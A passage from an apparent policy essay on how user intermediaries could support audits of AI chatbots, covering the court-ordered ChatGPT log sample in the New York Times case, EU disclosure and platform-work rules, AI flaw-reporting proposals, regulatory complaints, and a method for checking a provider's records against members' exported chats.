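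District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he reasoned that conversations without any of the publishers' work could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying. He also found that users were sufficiently protected by the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data. The article adds that when one side runs the search, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete. An auditor has the same reason to be wary of a provider that offers only search results.

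OpenAI's first version of the sample, from December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits, reported that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs.

In July the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and, because of deletions and a processing error, replaced about a tenth of the conversations the publishers had chosen (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up material online. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. OpenAI used the sample in an October brief, according to PayAuthors'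 *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI's expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000.

### How the court's sample compares with volunteers' logs

The court's sample has about 100 times as many conversations as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's four-country collection, and its users did not choose to take part. It could therefore give a much better estimate of how often a fault occurs. But a sample of a provider's records will include too few upsetting or embarrassing chats if people tend to delete them. Volunteers' exports have the same bias unless members export their chats before deleting them.

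Volunteers' logs are better for following people over time. The court's sample consists of individual conversations without user identities, so an analyst probably cannot trace one user's chats over several months and certainly cannot ask that user whether they stopped taking a medicine.

Unlike volunteers, who can refuse an audit or withdraw, the people in the court's sample had no say in the release of their chats. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified them. The judges considered users' privacy but heard about it mainly from OpenAI, which had its own reasons to limit disclosure. In June 2025, Wang had refused to let an individual ChatGPT user join the case to challenge an earlier order to preserve chats. An intermediary could ask to submit arguments for thousands of members and propose specific protections,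 such as a secure facility, although a court could refuse to hear it too.

The court's order does not directly help outside auditors, because only the parties and their experts can use the logs, and only for the lawsuit. An intermediary could help an injured member sue, but the member's lawyers would probably face similar restrictions on sharing what they obtained.

European claimants may soon find it easier to obtain evidence. A new EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI systems, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Someone who claims a product injured them can ask the court to order disclosure once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. A member's chat log and medical records could help meet that test. The directive covers only products that companies put on the market after that date, so it may not help the 40 complainants.

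### Information rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 already gives platform workers' representatives a right to information about algorithms. It covers ride-hailing, delivery and other work that people get through digital platforms. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026, but governments often miss such deadlines, so workers in some countries may not yet be able to use these rights.

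Platforms must tell workers' representatives how their automated systems monitor people and make decisions about them. Platforms must also evaluate the systems' effects on workers at least every two years, with the representatives' involvement. The representatives can choose an expert to help them. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate.

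The Uber and Ola drivers had to spend years in court to get part of this information. The directive also covers more than an individual access request, because it applies to the system as well as the data about each worker.

A union or a drivers' cooperative might qualify if national law recognises it as the workers' representative. An intermediary for chatbot users would not, because its members are customers. But a similar law for chatbots could require a large provider to explain model changes to recognised representatives of users and to pay for an expert to examine those changes. The law would need a way to decide who represents users, which is harder for hundreds of millions of people who share only an app than for employees.

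### Protection for people who find flaws

Auditors who test a live chatbot without permission may break its terms of use and lose their accounts. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But companies can still sue, and a test of medical advice may not count as security research.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, modelled on the one used in software security. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and would promise not to punish people who follow the rules. A coordinating body would pass reports to everyone affected, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on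 others.

Companies and regulators have adopted parts of this proposal. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories promise not to take legal action against outside evaluators who test in good faith and meet certain conditions, such as not misusing users' data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The promise concerns systemic risks, so it may not cover a test of ordinary health advice. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a legal commitment that companies can adopt to protect good-faith AI research. No central body for AI flaws appears to operate on the scale that Longpre and colleagues propose.

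An intermediary could do some of the coordinator's work. If members reported the same dangerous advice from three chatbots, the intermediary could combine their complaints into one standard report and send it to all three providers. Before replaying any conversations, it should ask each provider for written permission.

### Prompting inquiries and filing complaints

Even regulators with strong powers have to decide where to look. An intermediary can give them a clear description of a fault, the members' transcripts, message identifiers and the results of any replays. Volunteers' logs are good enough for this purpose. The intermediary could also approach the independent scientific panel that advises the AI Office, since the panel can issue a formal alert about a model that poses a systemic risk.

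A formal complaint takes more work but puts the matter on record. Under the DSA, users can authorise a non-profit body to complain to the regulator in their own country, much as they can under the GDPR. The regulator must hear both sides and keep them informed about the complaint's status. Article 85 of the AI Act lets more organisations complain but gives them fewer procedural rights. For a fault in ChatGPT's search function, the intermediary could file under both the DSA and the AI Act. It should get each member's agreement before attaching their transcript, because the provider may see it.

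### Checking a provider's records against members' logs

An auditor who receives records from a provider usually has to trust that they are complete. Members' copies let the auditor check this independently. The members do not have to be typical users, because the auditor compares each member's file with the provider's records of the same account.

Suppose 500 members agree to take part. They all export their histories on the same day, and the intermediary stores a hash of each file. The provider then deposits a hash of its records for every account in the country, which commits the provider to the contents of those records without revealing them. The intermediary names the 500 accounts only after this deposit, because the provider could take special care with those accounts if it knew the names earlier. The provider then releases the records for those accounts to the auditor.

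At 162 conversations each, the 500 members would have about 81,000 in total. Suppose 79,380 of these (98%) match exactly and the other 1,620 do not.

| Mismatch | Conversations | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the member's file | 900 | The member deleted the chat after exporting it, or the provider deleted it on schedule |
| Only in the provider's records | 400 | The member removed the chat before donating, or the export left it out |
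| In both, but with different text | 320 | Software redacted the text, or the member edited a prompt and received a second reply |

Staff ask members about the 900 conversations missing from the provider's records and learn that members had deleted 840 of them. The provider has to explain the other 60. If clinicians find dangerous advice in 1% of the matching conversations, they should expect at most about one case among these 60. Chance would not be a credible explanation for finding 12.

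Even that would not prove the provider hid anything. It might keep conversations with safety flags in a separate system that its staff forgot to search, much as Anthropic's search of its own transcripts missed a batch. A few members might have forged conversations before sending their files. But the auditor would have 60 message identifiers to ask about and good reason to inspect the provider's deletion records. If the records showed that staff deleted the conversations the day after learning of the audit, the evidence of concealment would be much stronger.

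A complete match would also let the auditor be confident that the provider's records had lost fewer than one conversation in 1,000 at random, since at that rate about 81 of the members' conversations would be missing. Selective omissions are harder to rule out. If the provider had left out business accounts, for instance, the comparison would not reveal it if none of the 500 members had one. The comparison also cannot verify system prompts or hidden reasoning.

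This check would have worked poorly on the sample in the New York Times case. The 20 million logs were at most about one in 1,000 of the tens of billions OpenAI held, so the sample would probably have included no more than about 80 of the 81,000 conversations. Removing identifying details might have made even those hard to match. An auditor who obtains a random sample should therefore also ask for the complete records of some consenting members.

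### Representing users in the design of audits

An audit can be thorough and still miss what worries users. The Illinois audits will concentrate on catastrophic risks, and a provider that pays for its own audit has little reason to add embarrassing questions. An intermediary could use the complaints it receives from users to propose better questions. It could, for example, ask the auditor to test conversations that last for weeks, or advice in languages that few of the provider's staff speak.

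Chatbot users lack the right to be consulted that platform workers have. The DSA's preamble encourages large services to involve users' representatives in their risk assessments where appropriate, but a provider can choose whom to invite and may prefer a friendly group.

The intermediary would also have to justify its claim to represent users. Its 20,000 members would be about 0.01% of the people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and those who join because of a bad experience may care about different risks from other users. It could ask a randomly chosen panel of users, including people who have never complained, to rank the questions for an audit. It should publish the panel's ranking beside its own members' priorities so the auditor can see where the two differ.
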